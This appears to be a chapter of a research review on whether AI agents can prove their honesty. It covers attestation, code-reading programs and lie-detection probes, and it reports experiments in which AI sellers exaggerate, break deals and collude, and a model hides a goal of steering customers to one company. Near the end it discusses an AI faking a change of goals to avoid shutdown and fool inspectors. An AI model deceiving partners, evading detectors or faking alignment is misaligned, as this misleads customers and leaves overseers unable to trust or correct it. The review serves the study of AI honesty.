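The Los Angeles grade cards came close to this design, since inspectors had scored the restaurants beforehand and cities adopted the rule at different times, but the grades measured hygiene rather than honesty. Andersen's collapse concerned honesty and took companies by surprise. Dyck and colleagues used it to count frauds, but it could also help answer the causal question. If verified honesty pays, then once the first suspicion had faded, former Andersen clients in which the scrutiny found no fraud should have been able to borrow more cheaply than similar companies that nobody had examined so closely.

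## Can an agent prove that it is honest?

A former Andersen client that passed the search for fraud had shown that its past accounts were clean. But a lender would also want to know how the company will behave next year, which old accounts can't show. A software agent might be able to give better evidence of its future behavior, because others can sometimes check the rules it will follow.

Suppose an investment firm uses a program to handle customers' orders. The firm promises that the program never buys shares for the firm just before a customer's large order pushes up the price. A customer might want to know four things.

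| What the customer wants to know | Tools | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the program did | Audits, public ledgers | The records leave out some trades |
| What code it runs | Hardware attestation, cryptographic proofs of computation | The firm runs a second program as well |
| What that code will do | Reading it, testing it, proving facts about it | A flaw is too subtle to find |
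| That nobody will change it | Code without an upgrade function, notice periods, deposits | The firm stops using the program |

An auditor can compare the firm's trades with its customers' orders. With a public ledger such as a blockchain, the firm can't quietly rewrite last month's trades. But the ledger contains only the trades that somebody entered, so it could miss shares the firm bought through a friendly company.

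Hardware attestation relies on sealed chips like those Schlegel and Sun propose for AI inspectors. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. The customer compares this fingerprint with that of the published code, and the two would differ if the firm had altered a single character. She has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has extracted the key. A cryptographic proof of computation shows, without a special chip, that a particular result came from running a particular program. Checking the proof can take much less work than running the program again, but producing it usually takes far more work than the computation itself, which is a serious obstacle for large AI models.

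A customer who knows what code the firm runs may still not know what the code will do. Tests cover only the situations someone thought of. A mathematical proof can cover every situation, but only for a property that someone has stated precisely. "Is honest" is too vague for such a proof, which would need a narrower rule such as "never buys within a minute before a customer's order."

Later changes to the program are the hardest to rule out. The firm could put the program on a blockchain and leave out the upgrade function, but then nobody could fix mistakes in the code. It could instead promise 30 days' notice of any change, so that customers have time to leave, and put down a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the promise.

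### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code before acting can cooperate where people who can't read each other would defect. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people each write a program that reads the other's code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither person could earn more by switching to a different program.

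Tennenholtz's simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With Hofstadter's payoffs, two copies get $3 each. An author who switches to a different program faces defection and gets at most $1, so neither author wants to switch.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call this solution fairly trivial and mention other researchers' objection that it is too fragile for practical use. Two companies could write programs that behave identically and still end up with $1 each because one programmer left an extra blank line. A program could instead run a copy of the other to see what it does, but this risks an endless loop. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs for conditional disclosure avoid the loop by occasionally cooperating without checking.

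Critch and colleagues study a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all strings of up to *k* characters for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

DUPOC cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate with it, however that program's code is written. Because it cooperates only after finding such a proof, nobody can exploit it, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. However, if the proof-length limit *k* is only 10 characters, DUPOC defects even against a program whose only instruction is to cooperate, because no proof of that fact is that short.

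When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both cooperate if *k* is large enough. One might expect both to defect, because the reasoning seems endless: each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it.

The explanation is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a proof system can show that a certain statement would be true if the statement had a proof. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. The argument for DUPOC goes like this:

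1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true.
3. The proof system can work this out from the code alone.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both programs cooperate.
5. Both programs find this proof and cooperate.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, so Critch had to extend it to limited lengths in 2019.

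The same argument shows that two copies of a more generous program, CUPOD, defect against each other. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, so "both programs defect" is now the statement that would be true if it had a proof. Most people who read the two programs would probably guess the opposite, that the generous pair cooperates and the suspicious pair doesn't, so even a few lines of fully open code can mislead a careful reader.

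DUPOC's search would take far too long in practice. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 characters, and one of Critch and colleagues' examples allows proofs of a billion characters. They expect their results to hold for real verification software, which searches more efficiently. An agent could also supply the proof along with its code, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But the proof would cover only how the agent treats one particular partner, so an agent could provably cooperate with DUPOC and still cheat everyone who can't read code.

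Partners seldom see all of each other's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) modelled eight programs, including DUPOC, that get only partial information about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that this information removes. A program cooperates if it is confident enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with.

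They then applied replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. More transparency generally led to more cooperation, and the change was abrupt. When programs required 80 percent confidence, populations ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. When programs required only 50 percent confidence, a transparency of 0.14 or less was enough for full cooperation, but when they required certainty, only full transparency was enough.

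In a few narrow ranges at low transparency, the populations cycled without settling. The single sharp threshold also depends on an assumption about some pairings whose outcome mathematicians can't yet determine. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but the transition was less orderly. If real markets behave at all like this model, small increases in transparency could have no effect for a long time before one has a large effect.

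### Showing code that never runs

The main objection is that an agent may show code it doesn't run. For example, an opportunist could publish DUPOC but run a program that always defects.

A partner doesn't need complete certainty, however. Suppose the published code is genuine with probability *q*. With Hofstadter's payoffs, a partner who cooperates gets $3 if it is genuine and nothing if it is fake, while one who defects gets $1 either way. Cooperating is better if 3*q* is more than 1, so the code only has to be more than one third likely to be genuine. But if a fake would cost the partner $100, the condition becomes

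3*q* − 100(1 − *q*) > 1

and *q* has to be more than about 98 percent.

One reply is that the code a machine runs is a physical fact, so others can investigate it. Besides attestation, a partner could send engineers to examine the machine, insist that the program run on a neutral company's computers, or check its logs at random. These methods only have to make cheating unprofitable. If faking an attestation costs $1 million, attestation protects a $10,000 deal much better than a $10 million one.

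But proving that a program is running doesn't prove that nothing else is. The investment firm could attest to its honest program on one machine and use another machine to trade ahead of its customers. To rule this out, the customers would need to know about all of the firm's computers, which is much more than most firms would reveal. It is sometimes easier to ensure that only the attested program can act. If only that program has the password to the trading account, a second program can't trade from it, although it could still leak the customers' plans.

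The two sides could also avoid having to trust each other's existing code by building a new agent together on neutral ground, watching each other do it, and handing the new agent whatever the deal concerns. They would still have to agree on what it should do, and either side could withhold part of what it was supposed to hand over.

### When one side understands less

Watching an AI being built protects a party only if it understands what it sees. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, discuss this problem for "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements between parties that don't trust each other. A treaty bot could apply terms that need judgement, which are hard to write into an ordinary contract. For example, two countries might use one to decide whether a new laboratory breaks a ban on biological weapons.

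Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that the parties could make such a system trustworthy by building it together and making it understandable to both. This fails if either party can't detect a subtle flaw that the other has planted, such as a rule that makes the system ignore one country's laboratories after a certain date.

Alternatively, the less capable party could design the system, and the more capable one could inspect and accept it. The weaker side then has little to fear from hidden flaws because it wrote the code, and the stronger side is capable enough to check the code for itself. This fails if the weaker side can't build a good enough system. That could happen often, since Bostrom and Shulman think many treaty bots would need at least human-level intelligence.

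If the gap between the parties is wide enough, neither procedure works. The weaker party could hire an expert, but it would then have to trust the expert. Bostrom and Shulman, like Schlegel and Sun, propose an inspector that forgets, and they suggest making its code open so that all parties can verify how it works. But open code wouldn't help a weaker party that can't tell whether the inspector has a flaw.

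A very capable agent could show everything to a less capable customer and still leave the customer with good reason to worry. The customer would then have little reason to prefer that agent to one that offers a large deposit but shows nothing, which weakens the market pressure for openness.

### How far can anyone check an AI model?

Even experts have this problem with present AI models. A language model consists of a fairly short program and billions of numbers called weights. The program does arithmetic with the weights and the text it receives. An honest model and a dishonest one can use exactly the same program and differ only in their weights. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, until the model's answers score better, so no programmer chooses them one by one.

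A model may behave as if it had a rule such as "if a customer asks about the commission, deny it", but nobody writes that rule as a line an inspector could find. Someone with a complete copy of the weights can run the model on any question and see its answer, but that doesn't show how it will answer questions nobody has tried.

Researchers look for signs of lying in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it answers. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) argues that a model that lies strategically probably has to keep track of the truth to keep its story consistent. If so, a small program called a probe could be trained to detect the lie from the model's activations. But a probe can miss information or pick up the wrong pattern, and a model might deny something by reflex without representing the truth at all.

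Most of this research defines a lie as a statement the model believes is false. A model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements could pass tests based on this definition and still be dishonest.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, compares methods in five settings where models lie. In one, the researchers trained a model to follow instructions written in a simple code and to deny having received any. In another, an ordinary model gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to want the information for something harmful.

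The models were honest 27 percent of the time on average. Further training on unrelated examples of honest answers raised this to 52 percent, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65 percent. More elaborate methods, such as altering the models' activations directly, did worse.

Lie detection improved less. Wang and colleagues measured it by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Asking the model whether its own statements were true scored 0.82. The best method, asking the same question of a model with the extra honesty training, scored 0.88.

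In 2026 tests, the accuracy of AI lie detectors varied widely with the kind of lie. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide something. One model assumed that its user was a woman and used feminine forms when it translated her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender. Three detectors that relied on activations or on the probabilities of a model's answers had a typical accuracy of 81 to 85 percent on models instructed to lie. On models that had learned to lie in training, their accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent, where guessing would score 50. A separate AI system that read the models' written reasoning reached 82 percent, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning gave away. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model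 believes.

In a contest in July 2026, the leading team scored an AUROC of about 0.97 with access to the models' internals and 0.95 without it. These scores come from the data that teams used to tune their methods. The research group EleutherAI, which finished just behind, mostly had a second AI model check the suspect model's factual claims. This works well when the second model knows the truth, but it can't look up whether the suspect model has a hidden goal.

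*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results on hidden goals. The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 conversations and tested them on eight models, each of which denied a goal it had and other goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. The researchers think the last model may not have believed it had the goal. A much simpler measure, how strongly the model leaned towards admitting a lie when asked, did about as well in the typical case.

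One of the eight models steered business customers toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so. The probe caught 94 percent of its false denials and wrongly flagged 2 percent of its honest ones. When its instructions described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally but still denied the goal if asked, and the probe caught only 2 percent of those denials. An inspector with a free account would have learned almost nothing about how the model treated businesses.

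A detector can also have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that ranked one kind of lie well, yet caught none of those lies at a threshold strict enough to flag only 1 percent of ordinary answers. In the paper's comparison of six detectors on four models, with each detector set to flag 1 percent of honest answers, none caught more than 47 percent of the lies. Some detectors in the paper reacted mainly to the words "I do not know", whether or not the model knew the answer.

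To see what these error rates mean for a customer, suppose 1,000 agents deny having a hidden goal and 100 of them are lying.

| Lies caught | Honest denials flagged | Liars that pass | Honest agents that pass | Share of liars among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 2% | 6 | 882 | 0.7% |
| 47% | 1% | 53 | 891 | 5.6% |
| 2% | 2% | 98 | 882 | 10% |

The top row uses the Bird Labs result for business customers, and a pass is valuable there. The middle row uses the best rate that Al Zami and colleagues found at their strict setting, and a pass roughly halves the risk that the agent is lying. The bottom row uses the Bird Labs result for free customers, and a pass leaves that risk at one in ten, the same as before the test. A customer who sees only a certificate can't tell which row applies.

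If certificates brought in business, developers would also have a reason to train models to pass the tests. Cooney and colleagues didn't test their detectors against models trained to evade them. FAR.AI's team expects that ordinary training is less likely to teach models to fool a probe than to fool a monitor that reads only their answers, partly because suppressing a model's internal representations tends to make it less capable. That is some reassurance about accidental evasion, but less about a developer who deliberately tries to beat the test.

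Even a reliable certificate would apply only to the model the inspector examined, with the instructions it had at the time. The Bird Labs model had the same weights for both kinds of customer, so attesting to the weights alone would not have exposed the difference. The chip's fingerprint would also have to cover the model's instructions, and the inspector would have to test the model under those instructions.

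## What happens when AI agents buy and sell?

A company that uses an AI model to sell its goods may never ask whether the model is honest, and its customers may be unable to find out. Researchers have begun to study how models behave in that position by having them trade with one another or with people. Most of these experiments show only what a model does when lying might be profitable. A few test learning by training models on the results. Only one tests selection, by removing agents that do badly and copying those that do well.

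### Descriptions that buyers can't check

AI agents often rely on outside tools, such as programs that look up product data, and choose among them by reading short descriptions. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two markets, one with ten real data tools for Amazon and one with ten for Instagram. They ran every tool beforehand, so they knew which of 360 questions each one could answer. The best Amazon tool answered 92 percent and four answered none. A buyer who picked at random would succeed 28 percent of the time.

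Each tool had an AI seller that could rewrite its description before every round. The seller saw a real sample of the tool's output, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its instructions gave it one objective, to get its tool chosen more often, and didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. The AI buyers saw only the descriptions. All the tools had the same price. They appeared under random code names, so no seller could build a reputation.

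All five seller models made more and more claims, including claims about things their tools usually couldn't deliver. By the end, Gemini 3.8 Flash made 4.7 claims per Amazon description that contradicted the sample it had seen, while no other model made more than 0.8. The best tool usually lost customers, though not under every model.

| Seller model | Best Amazon tool's share of choices | Best Instagram tool's share of choices |
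|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

With the first four models, the lost customers went to other capable tools, and buyers succeeded about as often as before. Fuller descriptions often helped them tell the capable tools apart. But the Gemini sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools all sounded alike. Buyers then mostly chose the first tool listed, and their success on Amazon fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent. One seller won customers when it presented a database of sellers' contact details as a product data tool, although the database answered none of the questions.

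The experiment mainly shows how sellers behave under incentives. Dishonest wording spread by imitation, but no seller left the market and no model changed. All ten sellers in a market also used the same model, so the experiment can't show whether an honest Claude seller would lose to a dishonest Gemini one.

It does suggest how dishonest models could spread. The four weakest tools together won at most 18 of 7,200 choices in any market run by the other models, but between 867 and 1,926 in the Gemini markets. If that advantage carried over to markets where sellers run different models, the owner of a useless tool would have good reason to pick the model that exaggerates most. In a shorter test, adding one sentence that told sellers to claim only what their tools return made Gemini's exaggeration mild, but the owner of a useless tool would have no reason to add it. Tang and colleagues suggest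 that the platform publish its own records of what each tool returns, which would give buyers better evidence than sellers' claims.

### Misleading a bargaining partner

AI agents don't always gain from being dishonest. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of AI agents bargain over groceries. Suppose a seller can get $1 for a bag of rice elsewhere and a buyer can find one elsewhere for $2. Any price in between benefits both, and $1.50 splits the $1 gain equally. The agents exchanged messages and offers for up to six rounds. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint between the two.

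In some trials, one agent knew both limits while the other knew only its own and a likely range for its partner's. The informed agent got less than half of the gain with all five models tested, although theory predicts that it will take most of it. Informed sellers averaged 28 to 42 percent, and informed buyers 32 to 37 percent. In the rice example, an informed seller using Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get about $1.29.

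The informed agents lost out, but not because they were honest. A judge model scored them from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness, with 2 for keeping quiet without lying. Their averages ranged from 1.0 to 1.3, close to the score for statements that are technically true but misleading. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that these statements weren't convincing enough to move the price. The uninformed agents gained by opening with ambitious offers, and the informed agents then made concessions toward those offers.

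This doesn't show that honesty would have earned more. Each model bargained with a copy of itself, so every model's average share was close to half, whatever its honesty score. The agents also had no memory of earlier deals, so an agent couldn't damage its reputation by misleading a partner.

Models also readily break promises that nothing enforces. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games where players announce an action and then privately choose one. The models departed from their announcements in about 57 percent of cases. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke.

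For *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three models play games for ten rounds and recorded their private plans. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had planned more than 90 percent of their broken promises. Yet the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break its word almost every time in another. This is a problem for any market meant to select for honest dispositions, because an agent's good record in one kind of dealing may be a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

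### Profitable dishonesty at the vending machine

Vending-Bench, created by the AI testing company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. In the competitive version, several models sell to the same customers, watch one another's prices and exchange emails, so they can learn over time whom to trust.

According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182. It invented bids from other suppliers, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) counts 11 broken agreements, far more than its rivals broke. Some of these agreements were meant to keep prices up, so breaking them may have benefited customers. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly on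 a smaller scale. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the model proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Results for other Claude models make it harder to attribute the profit to dishonesty. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 also out-earned its rivals while avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the later Opus 4.8 gave up most of this conduct and earned less. But at its highest setting, it also reasoned for so long that it had to compress its memory more than twice as often, which could explain its lower earnings.

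Claude Fable 5 was dishonest but not especially successful. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* says that the model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. The model still underperformed on Vending-Bench, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*.

A much larger comparison found no link between a model's profit rank and how often it sent false, manipulative, collusive or threatening emails. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another in 20 competitive runs. They put 12.6 percent in these categories, and false factual claims were the most common kind. The profit rank came from the version of the test where each model runs its business alone, so it measures general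 business skill more than success against these rivals.

Circumstances seemed to matter more. The odds that an agent sent a dishonest or otherwise improper email were 65 percent higher after it had received one, and 58 percent higher when its stock was low. These circumstances weren't randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the increases. A better test of whether lying is profitable would run the same model in the same market with and without an instruction never to lie.

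### Training for sales and votes

Developers can also train a model directly on its commercial results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model simulated an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two messages and explained their choice. El and Zou trained each model to produce messages like the winning ones and, in one version, to predict the audience's explanations as well. They compared each trained model with the original, using GPT-4o to check for false content. These are the results for the version that also predicted explanations.

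| Task | Model | Contests won against original | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In a test with human participants, people chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches 520 times out of 925, so the improvement wasn't limited to a simulated audience.

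The figures don't establish that the models won by giving up honesty, although the title implies it. Llama's rate of false pitches rose by about 0.3 percentage points, so even if every extra falsehood had turned a certain loss into a certain sale, that would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Llama also won more social media contests while posting less disinformation. Training for popularity can therefore make a model less honest even when the falsehoods bring in few sales, because the training never penalises them.

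Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained Qwen3-8B to bargain, using its share of the gain as the reward. A trained buyer lowered the average price by about 45 cents for every dollar at stake. A trained seller raised it by 35 or 47 cents, depending on the training method. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 points for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. With one method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better buying elsewhere.

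When one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides together lost up to 14 percent of the available gain. In a sample conversation, its messages were as bland as before training, but its offers were far more aggressive. So the extra money may have come from tougher offers, which an honest agent could also make.

Training can also make models more honest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents. It confirmed that each agent knew what a customer was entitled to before giving the agent an incentive to deny it. The models varied widely in how often they deceived the customer, and further training aimed at honesty reduced the deception. The honesty of AI sellers will therefore depend partly on what their developers reward.

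### When people choose between humans and bots

Reliable agents can win business if customers see how each deal turns out. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 975 people. In each round, one player had 10 points and could keep them or entrust them to one of two candidates. Entrusted points tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. Before choosing, the player could ask both candidates a question, and many candidates promised a generous return.

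Some candidates were bots using the model GPT-4o. In the first experiment they returned 19.1 points on average, while the people they competed with returned 11.4. The bots also kept their promises more reliably. But when nobody knew which candidates were bots, players chose bots 41 percent of the time and humans 45 percent. The bots wrote much longer messages, and picking the longer message would have found a bot in 95 percent of the rounds that had one. Players didn't notice this, and they attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans.

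In the second experiment, some groups saw labels that identified the bots. At first the labels hurt the bots. In the first two rounds, players chose bots 36 percent of the time and humans 53 percent. In the second half of the game, they chose bots 54 percent of the time and humans 39 percent. Labels helped players form more accurate expectations, but bots also overtook humans without them, by 50 to 41 percent, when Jiang and colleagues extended the game to 18 rounds.

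The bots behaved the same way throughout, so only the players were learning. The players may also have been rewarding generosity more than honesty. A candidate who promised 5 points and returned exactly 5 would be honest but too ungenerous to be worth choosing.

Competition didn't make the humans behave better either. In the second experiment's labelled groups, humans returned less as they lost business. Because candidates were anonymous, players could learn only how humans or bots behaved in general, so a generous human shared the benefit with every other human.

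### Ratings based on complaints

A platform can reward honest sellers without inspecting them. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI merchants write product listings in crowded markets. Even when the merchants were told to be honest, 63 to 80 percent of the features they added were false. When AI buyers compared an honest listing with one containing invented features, they preferred the dishonest listing at least 80 percent of the time.

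The platform in this experiment never learns the truth and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues lower a seller's reputation each round by

*c*(1 + λ*r*)(*D* − τ)

whenever the complaint rate *D* is above τ, and by nothing otherwise. Here *r* is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. They set τ at about 7.5 percent and λ at about 3.6. If 5 percent of an honest seller's customers complain by mistake, the seller loses nothing. If 12 percent complain, the penalty is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The difference makes up for customers checking trusted sellers less carefully and so complaining less often when misled.

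Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 percent under a flat penalty that didn't forgive mistaken complaints. Dishonest merchants lost sales but kept inventing features at almost the same rate. They changed only when the researchers also gave them a short note after each fall in reputation. The note told them to watch their rating and sales and reconsider what they had just changed, but didn't mention honesty. When merchants kept this lesson in memory, invention fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. An unrelated note given at the same times had no effect.

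These merchants responded to incentives like opportunists, lying when there was no penalty and mostly stopping once it had lost them sales. The need for a note shows that a penalty may not reform an agent that fails to connect its losses with its lies. Selection would work even on agents that never made this connection, but no merchant in this experiment had to close when its sales fell.

### A market that removes the poorest

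*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulates a labour market with this kind of selection. Its 25 agents, drawn from five model families, hire one another for tasks such as data analysis. The employer inspects the finished work and pays between half and all of the agreed price. Agents can see how others have paid. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

Employers that had paid a larger share of the agreed price tended to end up richer. The correlation was 0.44, so payment history accounts for about a fifth of the variation in wealth. But rich agents may find it easier to pay in full, just as profitable companies may find it easier to behave well. Underpayment also isn't always dishonest, because employers were poor at judging mediocre work. They underpaid for 14 percent of the work that was objectively adequate.

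The main runs lasted 24 rounds, which allows at most four replacements, too few to show whether honest employers were spreading. Instructions to be honest didn't consistently reduce payment problems. When Liu and colleagues replaced three agents every three rounds, the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply, possibly because agents had less time to find reliable partners.

Liu and colleagues also told agents which model family they were dealing with. Agents then traded much less with agents from other families, and neither the work nor their wealth improved overall. Jiang and colleagues' labels helped people because bots returned more than humans did. An agent's model family may be a much weaker sign of whether it will pay. Forced disclosure can therefore divide a market without directing business to honest agents.

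### When buyers have assistants

AI can also help customers act on small print that sellers hope they will ignore. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market with 200 AI renters and six AI sellers. The contracts included a refuelling fee and an optional extra that the seller had already ticked. Half the renters received an assistant that could cancel the extra for them. On-time cancellations rose from 36 percent of rentals to 97 percent.

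Renters with assistants saved $13.70 a day while sellers kept their old terms. After sellers raised their daily rates by about $4.40 and cut their fees, the saving fell to $8.70. A simpler forecast, based on the agents' measured behaviour, was that renters without assistants would pay $3.60 more. In the simulation they paid $0.38 more, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Sellers could earn a verified transparency badge if they listed both charges clearly and didn't obstruct cancellation. On average, 5.6 of the six sellers held it. The badge was worth about $6.50 to a renter and $2 to an assistant, so sellers had good reason to want it. This result is the closest any of these experiments comes to unraveling, but the assistants didn't cause it, since the badge was about as common without them. Sellers with a badge could still charge the fees if they disclosed them.

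The simulated renters read the terms on 82.5 percent of days, but field studies find that only 0.1 to 1 percent of real shoppers open such documents, so real sellers might gain much less from a badge. The sellers' behavior also depended on the model they ran on. When Huang and Xiao changed only that model, sellers charged no fees 87 percent of the time after the assistants arrived, up from 19 percent. As in Tang and colleagues' market, sellers behaved very differently under the same incentive.

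### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Can buyers check claims? | Do they remember sellers? | Can they choose partners? | What happened | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Exaggeration spread, severely under one model | Behaviour under incentive, with some imitation |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | No | No | No | Agents misled without gaining, and training made them richer and less honest | Behaviour under incentive, then learning |
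| El and Zou | No | No | Yes | Trained models won more often and usually made more false claims | Learning |
| Li and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Profit rank didn't predict dishonest emails | Behaviour under incentive |
| Jiang and colleagues | Only afterwards | As a group | Yes | More reliable bots eventually won | Learning by customers |
| Yang and colleagues | No, but they can complain | Through ratings | Yes | Penalties with reminders reduced lying | Behaviour under incentive |
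| Liu and colleagues | Partly, after delivery | Yes | Yes | Better payers were richer, but identity labels didn't help | Slow selection |
| Huang and Xiao | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Nearly all sellers took the badge | Behaviour under incentive |

Dishonesty generally did best where buyers could neither check a claim nor remember who had made it. Reliable agents did better where somebody kept track of results. The theory predicts this, but the studies use different models, goods and definitions of honesty, so the table can't show that checking and memory caused the difference. Vending-Bench doesn't fit the pattern well, because its agents deal with the same rivals all year and some still lie to them.

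Comparisons within a single study are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed one condition and held the rest fixed. They show that an instruction, a label or a well-timed reminder can change how agents behave or whom others choose, but not that honest agents would take over a market.

None of these experiments measures what an agent loses by refusing inspection. The transparency badge experiment comes closest, but so few sellers went without the badge that there was hardly anyone to compare. Tang and colleagues' market would suit a direct test. Researchers could instruct a randomly chosen half of the sellers to claim only what their tools return, and let every seller decide whether to display the platform's records. If owners could then switch to whichever kind of seller was winning more customers, the experiment would show whether sellers lose customers by withholding their records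 and whether honesty spreads.

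## Would the pressure hold in a world of very capable AI agents?

The AI agents in those experiments couldn't read one another's goals, and their developers' training had largely determined how they would behave. More capable agents might inspect each other closely and rewrite themselves. A trading partner could then demand an honest disposition as well as a record of honest dealing, and an agent that lacked the disposition could rewrite itself to have it.

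### Changing goals to win trust

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants only to make paperclips and whose programmers can switch it off. It considers promising to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goals so that it cares equally about paperclips and about what the programmers want, and later makes those goals easier for people to read. This serves its original goal, because it can't make paperclips if it is switched off.

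For such a change to make sense, the AI must expect it to serve its existing goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least in part. Miller and colleagues think that refusing to change would then count against the AI. They imagine that people could, at some cost, cast a spell on themselves before a first date or a criminal trial that forced them to tell the truth. Once everyone knows about the spell, people who don't cast it look worse than they did before it existed. Grossman's apple seller faced the same pressure over the contents of a box, but here it applies to an AI's disposition to cheat, which no certificate could show.

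Reputation would matter less among very capable AI agents. An agent that cheats can rewrite itself afterwards to win back trust, so it has less to lose by cheating, and its partners have more reason to examine its goals than its record.

Miller and colleagues give no figures, but a simple example shows how much depends on the examination. Suppose the AI can make 100 paperclips alone, and partners who trust it would triple its resources. If it really changes, it spends half its resources on what the partners want.

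| What the AI does | Paperclips if partners trust it | Paperclips if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Openly keeps its goals | – | 100 |
| Really changes its goals | 150 | 50 |
| Pretends to change them | 300 | 100 |

A real change beats no change if partners are more than 50 percent likely to believe it, but pretending may still be better. A real change that partners always recognise brings 150 paperclips, while a pretence that fools them with probability *f* brings an average of 100 + 200*f*, which is more when *f* is above one quarter. Inspectors who miss a third of the fakes would give every paperclip maker a reason to fake. At the strict setting that Al Zami and colleagues tested, the best lie detector missed more than half of the lies.

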